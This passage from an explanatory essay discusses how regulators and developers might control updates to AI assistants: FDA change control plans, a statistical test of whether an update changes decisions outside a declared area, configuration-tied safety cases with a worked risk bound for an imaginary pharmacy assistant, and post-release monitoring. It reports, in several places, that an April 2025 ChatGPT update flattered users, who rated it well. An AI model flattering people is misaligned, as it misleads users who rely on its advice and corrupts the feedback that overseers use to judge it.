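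FDA's approach would not work well for a whole general-purpose assistant. FDA wants a plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device's intended use has to stay the same. ChatGPT has no comparably narrow use. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The update also shows that approving types of change separately isn't enough. Each of its changes had looked good separately, so a plan would have to require a test of the combined product.

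In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no rules. In it, the agency warns that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its traditional testing methods (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The paper covers changes to prompts and guardrails as well as models, including updates by an outside model developer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA considers change control plans as one option for handling these changes.

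Under FDA's proposal, manufacturers would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the underlying model alone. After a change, they could test it again on the same abilities, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Model developers could also give FDA confidential information about their models, including a commitment to announce updates. FDA's guidance on change control plans still sets no accuracy standard for AI judges that grade answers, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), although grading thousands of open-ended answers would be difficult without them.

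Usama and Qadir describe a statistical test for whether an update changes a model's decisions outside the area its developer declared. Before training, the developer states which kinds of request the update should affect and publishes a hash of that statement, so that nobody can rewrite it later. Afterward, the developer runs the old and new models on the same traffic and counts how often their decisions differ outside the declared area. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares the two models' decisions.

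Ordinary training methods did badly on this test. When the researchers trained models for a new subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. Results improved greatly when they also trained the new model to keep the old one's decisions on a sample of other requests. They could then use a few hundred to a few thousand requests to show that at most 5% of decisions outside the area had changed.

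The method worked for multiple-choice decisions but not for open-ended chat. Grouping requests differently on the computers changed the substance of 11% to 21% of chat responses, even when the model was unchanged. With that much background variation, no update could pass a 5% limit. A developer could still apply the test to a narrow decision within a chat, such as whether the assistant refuses a request or recommends emergency care.

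Advance approval is therefore more promising for parts of an assistant than for the whole. For Fern, the imaginary pharmacy assistant, a plan could allow weekly updates to the medicine-label database if the doses still match the official labels. It could also allow retraining the poisons classifier if the new version catches at least as many dangerous requests in a hidden test set as the old one. The plan would not cover replacing the main model, because that could change how Fern handles almost any conversation.

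### Safety cases tied to a configuration

A safety case can also help engineers decide what to retest. It should identify the exact configuration it covers, for example by the hash of the system's manifest, and link each piece of evidence to the components it depends on. When engineers change a component, they know which evidence to renew. If Fern gets a new label database, its owner repeats the dosing tests but can probably keep the self-harm results. After a change of main model, its owner must renew almost all the evidence.

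The argument also depends on how people use the product. Suppose Fern's safety case claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations will include a dangerous dose. Its owner has tested 1,500 realistic conversations about doses and found no dangerous answers. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 0.2%. If 2% of all conversations are about doses, and only those can produce a dangerous dose, the upper limit for Fern as a whole is

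*0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004*

This is 0.4 in 10,000, so the evidence supports the claim. Suppose that during a flu outbreak, monitoring shows that 6% of conversations are about doses. The upper limit rises to 1.2 in 10,000, and the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though Fern's configuration has not changed. Fern's owner could test another 1,500 conversations. If those also contained no dangerous answers, the limit would fall to 0.6 in 10,000.

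None of the three trigger rules would require a test in the flu example, because each applies only when someone changes the product. A safety case should therefore state in advance which monitoring results would reopen it, such as a change in what users ask, a rise in complaints or a newly discovered attack.

Linking evidence to components can miss problems too, because engineers can overlook a dependency and several changes can interact in ways that none of them expected. The owner should therefore still run some tests of the whole product after each major release. Monitoring also needs suitable measures. Users' ratings of the April 2025 update were misleading because people liked the flattery. Having experts review a random sample of conversations, with safeguards for users' privacy, would have been better.

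Monitoring can partly replace testing before release. FDA is asking whether it should authorize generative AI devices with more uncertainty if manufacturers then monitor them closely. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly supports this approach because a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring can find a failure only after it has reached users. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within two days of completing the release, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore release an update to a small group first and have experts review some of that group's conversations before releasing it to everyone.
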